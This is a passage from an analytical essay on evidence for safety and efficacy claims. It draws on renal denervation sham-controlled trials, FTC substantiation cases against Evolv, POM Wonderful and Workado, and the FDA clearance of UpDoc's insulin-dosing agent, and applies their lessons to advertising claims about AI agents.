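After six months, systolic pressure measured in the clinic had fallen by 14.13 mm Hg in the denervation group and by 11.74 in the sham group, a difference of 2.39. In an editorial published with the trial, Messerli and Bangalore, in *Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension?*, set the results beside those of HTN-2:

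| Change in systolic pressure at six months (mm Hg) | Denervation | Control | Advantage of denervation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTN-2, in the clinic | −32 | +1 | 33 |
| HTN-2, 24-hour monitor | −11 | −3 | 8 |
| HTN-3, in the clinic | −14.1 | −11.7 | 2.4 |
| HTN-3, 24-hour monitor | −6.8 | −4.8 | 2.0 |

The p-value for the main result was 0.26, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is easy to misread because Bhatt and colleagues tested whether denervation beat the sham by the 5 mm Hg margin that Medtronic and the FDA had agreed to require, not whether it beat the sham at all. The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It runs from an advantage of 6.89 mm Hg for denervation to a disadvantage of 2.12 mm Hg, so the result is consistent with denervation having no effect.

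Blood pressure in the sham group fell significantly from its starting level (p < 0.001). A company that tested only the sham procedure, in a study designed like HTN-1, could have claimed that it was an effective treatment.

### What each safeguard removed

Some of the apparent benefit in the early studies came from how the researchers chose patients. Blood pressure varies from day to day. Someone whose systolic pressure averages 155 can enter a study with a cutoff of 160 only on a day when it is unusually high, and will probably have a lower reading at the next visit even without treatment. This is called regression to the mean. People also tend to take better care of themselves while researchers are watching them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Both effects also occur in a control group, so subtracting the control group's change from the treated group's change removes them. Random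 assignment makes it likely that the two groups are similar at the start, including in ways nobody measured.

HTN-2 had random assignment and a control group, and still produced a difference of 33 mm Hg. Its patients knew which group they were in, which may have changed their behavior. Bhatt and colleagues note that more than half of patients with resistant hypertension don't take their drugs as prescribed. Patients may start taking them after a procedure on their kidney arteries, but those in the control group have no new reason to. A sham procedure removes this difference, along with any other effect of patients believing they were treated.

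Blinding the staff removes a separate bias. A nurse who expects a lower reading can retake a high one or round it down without meaning to. HTN-2 showed a possible sign of this bias. The advantage of denervation was only 8 mm Hg on automatic 24-hour monitors, a quarter of what staff measured in the clinic. The monitor figure was imprecise because only 45 patients had monitor data, but the gap deserved more attention than it got.

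HTN-2's main problem was not its size. For a difference d between two averages, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Patients' results in HTN-3 varied with a standard deviation (SD) of about 25 mm Hg. If denervation lowered blood pressure by 33 mm Hg more than a sham, a trial would need only about nine patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fifty per group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 14 mm Hg. If HTN-2 had included a sham group, it probably could have shown, more than three years before HTN-3 did, that its headline figure was far too high.

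The large effect reappeared after the blinding ended. Sensible Medicine's *Study-of-the-Week* criticizes a later report from the HTN-3 investigators, in which denervation had a 22 mm Hg advantage after 36 months. By then patients knew which procedure they had received, and 101 of the sham group had chosen to undergo denervation. The 22 mm Hg figure is much closer to the unblinded result of HTN-2 than to HTN-3's own blinded result, although the benefit may have grown with time.

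### Objections to the trial

Medtronic suggested that the catheter had not destroyed enough nerves and that changes in medication had obscured the results. *The Role of Renal Denervation in the Treatment of Hypertension in Canada* adds operator inexperience as a possible explanation. Bhatt and colleagues found no sign that results improved with practice, but they had no practical way to check whether the catheter had destroyed the nerves. HTN-3 therefore left open whether a better device could work. It was still a fair test of the product on sale because all three studies used the same catheter, as Messerli and Bangalore point out.

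Others objected to sham surgery itself. Scott Gottlieb, a physician who later ran the FDA, criticized the agency's growing demand for it in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2014. The think tank NCPA summarized his article in *FDA's Sham Regulations Impede Medical Innovation*, complaining that doctors had cut into patients' arteries at great expense without using a working device. But the trial's lead investigator argued in The Gray Sheet's *Renal Denervation Researcher Argues Sham Control Is Ethically Necessary* (2014) that sham controls are sometimes needed to keep patients from undergoing treatments that don't work.

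The investigator had the stronger case for using a sham control. One of the 171 sham patients had a major complication, and all of them had consented to the risk. Outside the United States, thousands of people had the full procedure although no one had shown that it worked better than a sham. The objection to sham controls has more force where the sham is dangerous or the patient would miss a treatment already known to work. It hardly applies to most software, because giving someone a dummy version involves no invasive procedure.

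### A second device and a smaller effect

Medtronic's redesigned catheter, the Symplicity Spyral, has four electrodes arranged in a spiral so that it can reach nerves all the way around the artery. Doctors also treat the artery's smaller branches. The FDA's *Executive Summary* (2023), written for a panel of outside advisers, describes two new sham-controlled trials.

In the first, SPYRAL HTN-OFF, 366 patients stopped taking their blood pressure drugs, so differences in who took their pills could not distort the result. After three months, 24-hour systolic pressure had fallen by 3.9 mm Hg more with denervation than with the sham. Under the trial's statistical model, the probability that denervation worked better than the sham was 99.96%. The second trial, SPYRAL HTN-ON, followed 337 patients who stayed on their drugs. After six months, the difference between the groups was 0.03 mm Hg, and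 the probability that denervation worked better was 50.8%.

Medtronic argued that patients in the sham group of HTN-ON had taken more medication, which would hide a benefit of denervation. It reanalyzed readings from periods when the drugs should have mattered less, and the FDA concluded that it was unclear how medication had affected the main result. The reanalysis also shows how unreliable small trials can be, even with a sham group. Between noon and 6 a.m., denervation had an advantage over the sham of 7.2 mm Hg among the first 80 patients, but a disadvantage of 0.2 mm Hg among the next 257.

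In 2018, the FDA's advisers said that a difference of 5 to 7 mm Hg from the sham would be clinically significant, and neither trial reached that level. In August 2023 the panel voted that the device was safe and effective but that its risks outweighed its benefits, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA approved it anyway on 17 November, shortly after approving a competing device from Recor Medical. The approval covers use alongside other treatment in patients whose blood pressure stays too high despite drugs and lifestyle changes. Those patients are more like the ones in HTN-ON, where the main result showed no benefit, than the ones in HTN-OFF.

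More than sixteen years passed between the first HTN-1 procedure and US approval, and much of that time went into building and testing a second product. Medtronic and Ardian's five main studies enrolled 1,497 patients, including the 153 who eventually took part in HTN-1. HTN-3 took about two and a half years from its first patient to publication. That is a feasible requirement for a device that its buyer had valued at $800 million.

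In its approval order, the FDA (2023) also required Medtronic to follow 1,300 patients in a registry. The registry has no control group, and its effectiveness goal is an average fall of 6 mm Hg in clinic blood pressure after six months. In HTN-3, the sham group's pressure fell nearly twice as much. The registry may reveal harms, but reaching that goal would be weak evidence that the device works.

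### What the trials showed about safety

HTN-3 met its safety goal, which was a major adverse event rate below 9.8%, a limit taken from historical data. Five of 361 denervation patients (1.4%) had a major adverse event, such as death, kidney failure or damage to an artery. A procedure that seriously harmed one patient in twenty would probably also have met the goal. The comparison with the sham group, where the rate was 0.6%, is more useful. The difference was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 2.5), so the trial could not rule out one extra serious harm for every 40 patients treated.

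Bhatt and colleagues wrote that denervation "appeared to be safe", which was reasonable in the ordinary sense that it caused few injuries. But it did not meet the FDA's definition of safety, because the trial had found no benefit to outweigh even a small risk. A company that advertises a product as safe based on such a trial should say which harms the researchers counted and what rate they would have accepted.

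The number of harms found also depends on the method used to detect them. In the SPYRAL trials, one of the first 253 treated patients had a major adverse event. The FDA worried that the procedure might also slowly narrow the renal arteries, and that ultrasound, Medtronic's main method of checking, could miss this narrowing. Ultrasound at six months found no significant narrowing in 180 patients who later had more detailed scans. Those scans, done at least a year after the procedure, suggested that arteries in seven of the patients had narrowed by more than half. Follow-up cleared three of the seven. Two others had images too poor to measure, and the remaining two had an estimated narrowing of 60%.

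Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose a device causes a stroke in one patient in 1,000. By the rule of three, researchers would need to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With the 364 denervation patients in HTN-3, they would have had a 69% chance of seeing none.

Seeing one case would not show that the device caused it, because some patients have strokes anyway. If the usual rate over the same period is also one in 1,000, the device doubles it to two in 1,000. The formula used earlier for hip failures then gives the number of patients needed in each group:

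n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999] / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The trial would need about 47,000 patients, 88 times as many as HTN-3. At HTN-3's enrollment rate, recruitment would take well over a century. Yet if a million people used the device, the extra risk would mean 1,000 additional strokes.

A trial of ordinary size can therefore support a claim only about common harms. Even the 1,300-patient registry has a 27% chance of recording no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. The FDA's order also requires Medtronic to report each year how many devices it has sold, the figure missing from the American reports on hip implants.

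## Evolv's weapons scanners and the advertising rule of proof before the claim

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express that is meant to spot weapons as people enter a building. Express isn't a medical device, so Evolv didn't have to run a trial like Medtronic's before selling it. But Evolv's promises to schools fell under the substantiation rule in advertising law. The same rule applies to consumer AI agents, most of which no regulator reviews before sale.

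### What Evolv told schools

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, when more than 800 schools in 40 states had Express scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv had advertised that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, even in people's pockets. It had also claimed that AI made Express faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and that schools would save 70% on labor.

Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to judge the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Ferguson was then one of the FTC's five commissioners and later its chairman. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the scanners detect only metal, so calling them something other than metal detectors was just marketing.

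Making any such scanner more sensitive reduces missed weapons but increases false alarms. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 Express missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv could have truthfully advertised a high detection rate at one setting and a low false alarm rate at another, but a school can use only one setting at a time.

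Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives only 58% of the time. NBC Chicago reported that a stabbing took place at a Columbus high school two months after the city's school district signed a $3 million contract with Evolv.

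The FTC also accused Evolv of misrepresenting who had tested the scanner. Evolv's marketing cited a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the center's experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Evolv published a 25-page version of the 52-page report.

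The FTC's complaint alleged that, at average settings, Evolv's Express scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives. Evolv said the FTC had challenged only some past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*). The settlement did leave the scanners themselves alone, but reliable detection is hard to separate from the core efficacy of a weapons detector.

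### What the settlement changed

A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results, or any important claim about its use of AI, unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. The order also covers claims made through pictures, endorsements and product names. Tesla's names for its driving software raise the same issue.

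Under the order, schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 had 60 days to decide whether to cancel, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using one. Presumably the FTC thought the excluded schools had seen for themselves how Express performed. That reasoning makes sense for false alarms, which a school would notice within a week, but much less for missed weapons, because nobody learns about a knife that gets through unless someone finds it or uses it.

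Schools that canceled stopped paying, but they got no refund for what they had already paid for the scanners. In 2021, the Supreme Court had ruled that the part of the FTC Act used against Evolv allows only orders about present and future conduct. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but they disagreed about the remedy. Ferguson supported the right to cancel, although he thought even that was at the edge of the FTC's authority. Holyoak argued in *Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv* that it went too far because it rewrote existing contracts.

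### A reasonable basis, in advance

The rule behind the Evolv case comes from the FTC's 1972 decision in its case against the drug company Pfizer. According to Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn product would anesthetize nerves in sensitive skin. The FTC decided that a company must have a reasonable basis for such a claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim would be illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

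The FTC can punish a company for an unsupported claim even if the claim is true. It reasons that an objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing. A robot maker that calls its product safe without testing it has therefore misled buyers, even if the robot never hurts anyone.

The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a company makes a claim when deciding whether to bring a case, how serious the gaps in the original evidence were, and how strict an order to seek. But it won't let the company fill those gaps with entirely new evidence.

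How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis depends on six factors, now called the Pfizer factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Suppose a company advertises a housework robot with the claim "this home agent is safe around children." The robot is strong, and its behavior depends on software. Parents can see how fast it moves, but they can't check what it will do when a toddler grabs its leg, so they have to rely on the company.

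The claim concerns safety, and the FTC has generally required scientific evidence for claims about health, safety or efficacy. The claim is also very broad, because it isn't limited to older children, supervised children or the current version of the software.

A truthful claim would let parents choose a safer robot, and a disabled parent might get help that was otherwise unavailable. However, a narrower claim, such as one about how hard the robot can grip, would provide some of the same benefit and need much less evidence.

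If the claim is false, children get hurt. The advertisement can make injuries more likely, because a parent who believes it may leave a small child alone with the robot. This factor is a strong reason to require more evidence.

Bench tests with child-sized dummies are fairly cheap, but measuring an injury rate takes far longer, and how long depends on how low a rate the company wants to demonstrate. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours near children without an injury would show with 95% confidence that the robot injures a child less than once in 10,000 hours. A hundred robots, each spending four hours a day near children, would log those hours in 75 days. But at one injury per 10,000 hours, a family using the robot that much could expect a child to be hurt about once every seven years, which few parents would call safe. Showing a rate below one injury in a million hours would take the same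 hundred robots more than 20 years.

Experts would probably want force measurements, tests with dummies that fall, grab and crawl as children do, and records from supervised homes. Household robots are new enough that experts may disagree about how much of each is needed.

Together, the factors call for strong evidence, and a company with a small test fleet could not gather enough before launch to support the unqualified claim. It could support a narrower one, such as "in 30,000 hours of supervised use in homes with children over five, no child was injured", if this was true and the company also said what the figure does not rule out.

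### Scientific evidence and the pomegranate case

Orders against advertisers often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence." The FTC's *Decision and Order* against the software company Workado defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.

The definition doesn't name a method, so it can apply to both pills and weapons scanners. It works best where a profession has settled standards. Cardiologists, for example, broadly agree on what makes a good trial. People who test AI agents agree on much less, so a company could probably find qualified experts to defend a fairly weak test.

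In *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, an opinion by Srinivasan (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington considered how far the FTC can go in demanding clinical trials. POM Wonderful had spent more than $35 million on medical research and used the results to advertise its pomegranate juice and supplements as protection against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

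One of POM's favorite studies compared ten patients who drank the juice for a year with nine who did not. It found that a measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% in the juice drinkers. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 people, then compared the juice with a placebo drink and found no significant difference. POM had the results of both by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on seventy advertisements that promoted the 30% figure without mentioning the larger studies.

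POM also advertised the more favorable of two measures in its erectile dysfunction study. A validated 15-question questionnaire showed almost no sign of a benefit (p = 0.72), while a single unvalidated question came close to statistical significance (p = 0.058). An AI company can do the same by running its agent on ten safety benchmarks and publishing only the best score.

In 2013 the FTC ordered POM to stop claiming that its products treat or prevent any disease unless it had at least two randomized controlled trials. The court upheld the requirement for one trial but struck down the blanket requirement for two. Advertising has some protection under the First Amendment, so the FTC had to show a reasonable fit between its rule and the goal of preventing deception. Srinivasan wrote that a two-trial rule would keep consumers from hearing about a product that one large, excellent trial had shown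 to work, even if plenty of other research supported that trial. The FTC's own experts had said that two trials were necessary for the heart disease claims but that one could be enough for the others.

POM argued that trials of food were too burdensome and that nobody could "'blind' a fruit". The court was not persuaded, since two of the three products were supplements and POM had already paid for placebo-controlled trials of the juice. Srinivasan added that a company unable to afford a trial can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research, but the disclosure has to be clear. POM had called some results "promising" or "preliminary", and the FTC found that these words did little to change the impression that the products worked.

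The court was ruling on disease claims, so the case does not require a randomized trial for every safety claim, but its reasoning applies to claims about cause and effect. A company that says its agent reduces falls among elderly users is making such a claim, and it needs a comparison group for the reasons the renal denervation trials showed. A good bench test is enough to support a claim that a robot stops within half a second of touching something.

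The evidence required also depends on what the advertisement says about the evidence. According to Srinivasan, the FTC uses the Pfizer factors to judge claims that a product works. When an advertisement claims that science has established that the product works, the FTC generally skips those factors and asks whether the evidence would satisfy the relevant scientists. A robot maker that advertises "tested in 500 homes with toddlers" must have done that testing. To advertise "scientifically proven safe", it would need proof that convinces experts, however expensive.

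### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The number came from a real test, but according to the FTC's complaint, the test used a different kind of text from what most customers would submit.

Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on summaries of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and advertised that it could also detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training. Workado did not test it under these conditions.

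The students had tested the model and published the results. On non-academic text, its best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC said in a press release that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This is a little unfair. If half of the test material was AI-written, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human writing, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would misclassify half of it. Customers could not tell from Workado's figure of 98.3% that the tool missed nearly half of the AI-written text but seldom misclassified human writing.

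The same gap between tests and claims can occur with any AI agent. If a company tests a home robot in tidy apartments with adult volunteers, the results don't support a claim about homes with toddlers. Running thousands of these tests would make the figure more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to those homes. A seller that builds its agent on someone else's model can't simply rely on the model's test results, because the testers may have had another use in mind.

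The FTC's final order against Workado, issued in August 2025, addresses this problem. Workado must keep records explaining why its test data suit the product's expected use and what it did to keep training data out of the tests. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints. The evidence must be timely, and it must be sufficient each time Workado repeats a claim. A similar order would make it risky to keep advertising last year's test result for an agent whose software changes every few weeks.

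Outsiders may not see any of these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement for Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order leaves it out. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. Competitors and researchers can check Workado's next accuracy figure only by testing the product themselves. They could check the last one because the Norwegian students had published their results.

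### The rule in late 2026

In December 2025 the FTC canceled an earlier settlement that had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. The reversal raised the question of whether the agency was giving up on such cases. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls it the FTC's first step under the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation.

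The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, however, not of making unsupported claims. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that the original complaint failed to show that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published a fake review made with the tool. It added that it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do. It had done so with Ferguson as chairman when it approved the final Workado order by a vote of 3–0, a month after the Action Plan came out.

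The FTC has since turned to the largest AI developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. These are demands for information, so they don't show that either company broke the law.

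Florida and eight other states have also sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

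State law may set different tests, but under the FTC's rule the first question would be what evidence OpenAI had when it told the public that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe. OpenAI would need to have measured how often the protections fail with teenagers, including those in distress or trying to get around them. "Industry-leading" may also need support, because a reader could think OpenAI had compared its protections with those of other companies.

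### Early proof, late enforcement

The Pfizer rule takes little government work, since the government has no products to approve and steps in only when something looks wrong. The rule has applied to sunburn cream, pomegranate juice, weapons scanners and a text detector without Congress writing a new law for each. Because the evidence required depends partly on the consequences of a false claim, a company needs more evidence to call a robot safe around children than to call it good at folding towels.

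Evolv could feasibly have gathered credible evidence of the kind the rule required. A tester could have carried knives and guns through the scanner and counted how many it caught. The tester would need about 300 passes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the scanner catches at least 99% of them. At two passes a minute, that would take two and a half hours. A proper test would take longer, because it would have to vary the weapons, where people carry them and the scanner's settings. Even so, the stadium test had revealed the scanner's weakness with knives by 2021, the year before the stabbing.

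The rule did not protect those students because nobody enforced it in time. The FTC filed its complaint 25 months after the stabbing. Workado ran its advertisements for about 19 months and had stopped them more than a year before the final order. Neither settlement included a fine or refunds, so a company that expected the same treatment could decide that advertising first and testing later is more profitable. Managers face some personal risk, however. In the POM case, the court upheld an order against the company's former president, who had authority over the advertisements, and held that the FTC did not have to prove he knew they were misleading.

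The rule also applies only when a company makes a claim. Workado got into trouble for publishing a specific number that anyone could compare with the students' results. A competitor that published no accuracy figure would have been harder to pursue, even if its detector was worse. This may discourage makers of AI agents from publishing safety results at all, and most agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had none.

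A company can be held to a safety claim it never states, because an implied claim counts even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably infer it. A video of a robot handing a cup to a laughing toddler could therefore imply that the robot is safe around toddlers. Vague wording protects the company better than silence does, because the rule covers objective claims, and it would be difficult to show that "a friendly addition to your family" is one. The company would not need to run any tests before using that phrase, though a buyer may find it just as reassuring as a promise of safety.

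## An insulin-dosing AI agent cleared by comparison with a dose calculator

An agent that gives people doses of medicine is a medical device, so a company needs the FDA's permission to sell it, however vaguely the company advertises it. UpDoc (2026), a California start-up, announced in June that it had this permission for the first device to use "patient-facing large language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

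The device is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause low blood sugar, which can make a person pass out within hours. The FDA cleared an UpDoc app for this purpose on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's newsletter, identifies this as the clearance UpDoc announced six months later.

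### Two accounts of one comparison

A clinician sets up the patient's plan in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A component called the UpDoc Agent handles the conversation, and cloud software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings.

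The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose from a clinician's instructions and the patient's readings. The FDA classifies both products as drug dose calculators, under a regulation written for devices that predict lung function.

The public can read two accounts of the comparison. In the table in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the two products have the same intended use, users and settings, and both need a prescription. The only difference in the table is the list of insulins they support. UpDoc wrote a longer summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. It compares many more features, including these:

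| | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data themselves | Keypad, chat or voice | Keypad |
| Symptoms affect the instructions | Yes | Not listed |
| Insulins supported | 14 | 11 |
| Limit on one adjustment | 20% by default, but the clinician can change it | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans |
| How often the dose can rise | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides | At most once a week |

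UpDoc names three key differences: the voice and chat interfaces, the logging of symptoms, and safety instructions such as telling a patient to eat something sweet. It doesn't include the timing of dose increases, although that difference could be large. If a patient's readings stayed high for four weeks, 20% increases would roughly double the dose if made every week, but multiply it by five if made every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would normally stop the increases well before that, so the safety of the faster schedule depends heavily on that maximum.

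The two accounts also describe the non-clinical evidence differently, though mostly in where they report it. UpDoc lists testing of software, cybersecurity and human factors (whether people can use the product without dangerous mistakes). The FDA entered "Not applicable" under non-clinical performance but discusses the software and human-factors evidence elsewhere in its summary. The accounts agree on clinical evidence. The FDA entered "Not applicable" under clinical studies, and UpDoc writes that "No clinical testing was performed."

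The human-factors studies included clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology. The FDA concluded that these users could use the app without errors that would compromise safety. It also accepted software documentation prepared to the standard for a "major level of concern", which applied because wrong dosing advice could hurt someone. Neither summary gives the number of participants, how many mistakes they made, or the results of any software test.

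### The case for clearance

UpDoc leaves the most dangerous decision, the insulin dose, to deterministic logic rather than the language model. The same inputs always produce the same dose, so engineers can test the logic like any other calculator. A clinician sets the limits and can see the patient's history. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a clinician review.

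Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports another law firm's view that this separation could be a blueprint for other developers. A company can validate a fixed dosing engine far more easily than a model that chooses treatments freely.

Usual care has risks too. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) report in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that nearly a quarter of the 33 million American adults with type 2 diabetes have poorly controlled blood sugar. Patients need frequent dose changes but typically get them at clinic visits three to six months apart. In this respect UpDoc differs from DePuy's hip, which entered a market where the existing product already worked well.

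d-Nav is also a better predicate than the old hips and meshes were. Bergenstal and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial at several centers and published the results in 2019. Comparison with d-Nav is therefore reasonable evidence for the part of UpDoc that does the same job, which is turning accurate readings into a dose under a clinician's plan.

### What the comparison leaves out

A deterministic calculator gives the wrong dose if it receives the wrong numbers. Suppose the app averages three morning readings and the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL. A patient with readings of 125, 128 and 115 has an average of 123 and needs no change. If the agent transcribes "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 134, and the calculator may raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is already on target. The agent could also fail to log a symptom because the patient said "a bit wobbly"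 instead of "dizzy", and the lock would never engage.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, also argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the main risk is that the model will extract the wrong facts or pass them to the wrong place. It found no mention of the model, its version or the validation method in the FDA's public records on UpDoc.

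UpDoc's table lists that its patients can use chat or voice while d-Nav's use a keypad. Judging whether chat and voice are as safe as the keypad requires knowing how often each method records a wrong value, and neither summary gives an error rate. The app may ask patients to confirm the value it recorded, which would catch many mistakes, but patients don't always listen closely to a question they answer every day.

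UpDoc could measure this error rate without a clinical trial. If the agent records one reading in 1,000 wrongly, a health system with 1,000 patients who each report one reading a day will have about one wrong entry daily. By the rule of three, UpDoc would need about 3,000 entries without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. It could collect them in a few days by asking people with different accents to report known numbers in their own words, against background noise. It may already have done so, since the FDA saw far more of the software file than the public can, and in that case publishing the result would cost almost nothing.

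The FDA may not consider UpDoc a generative AI device. After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI devices. The FDA uses the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". It may have decided that UpDoc's language model is not integral, because patients can type in their readings and fixed rules set the dose. Or the version it reviewed may have had no language model, since neither summary mentions one. Either way, the clearance is weak evidence that the language model is safe.

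UpDoc's announcement covers far more than the use the FDA cleared. The company describes a platform that can adjust medications, facilitate lab orders and coordinate with care teams, and says clinical AI "should be held to the highest standard". The clearance is for insulin instructions for one disease, and the FDA route used required no clinical data. A hospital manager who read only the announcement could easily think the FDA had tested the whole platform. UpDoc (2026) said in September that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

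Other companies can now cite UpDoc as a predicate, and Steptoe expects them to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. This process, called predicate drift, starts here with a conversational interface whose error rate nobody outside the company and the FDA knows.

### The founders' trial

UpDoc says in its announcement that its platform "follows a landmark clinical trial led by its founders at Stanford Medicine". Nayak and Vakili, the trial's first authors, later founded the company, according to *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes* (Flynn, 2024).

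The trial ran at four Stanford clinics from March 2021 to December 2022. Nayak and colleagues randomly assigned 39 adults who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin, but 32 completed enrollment, 16 in each group. One group received an Amazon smart speaker with an Alexa program that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin use, then told them what dose to take. The other group received a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log, and their own clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual. Everyone knew which group they were in.

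After eight weeks, 81% of patients who used the program had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 25% of the others. The median time to an optimal dose was 15 days with the program, while fewer than half of the other group reached an optimal dose within the 56-day trial.

This is good evidence that frequent adjustments help. The program changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians. The evidence that the voice interface helps is much weaker, because a paper chart with the same rules might have done as well. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the program with other dosing apps. They also note that blood sugar got worse in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

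The trial was too small to establish safety. Patients using the program reported 11 episodes of mild hypoglycemia, and those in the usual-care group reported 10. Nobody had a severe episode, but with only 16 patients using the program, the true rate of severe episodes could have been as high as 17% over eight weeks (95% confidence). The count of mild episodes is also uncertain because patients recorded their own data, and some in the usual-care group kept incomplete logs.

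The FDA cleared a different system from the one in the trial. Nayak and colleagues describe the trial system as "rules based and deterministic", running on Alexa and handling one type of insulin regimen. The cleared product is a phone app that supports 14 insulins, including mealtime ones, and takes symptoms into account. The company behind the app was founded three months after the trial ended. Fox reported in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers* that when the company launched in January 2024, it said it was using several language models, including GPT-4.

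Even so, Digital Health Insights attributed the trial's results to the product, writing in an article about the clearance that the trial had found "the technology" improved blood sugar control and insulin use. If an informed trade journalist drew this inference, other readers probably will too, which matters under the FTC's net-impression test. UpDoc could prevent this misunderstanding by adding one sentence saying that the trial tested an earlier system without a large language model.

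### Changes accepted in advance

The FDA also cleared UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes the company can make without a new application. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

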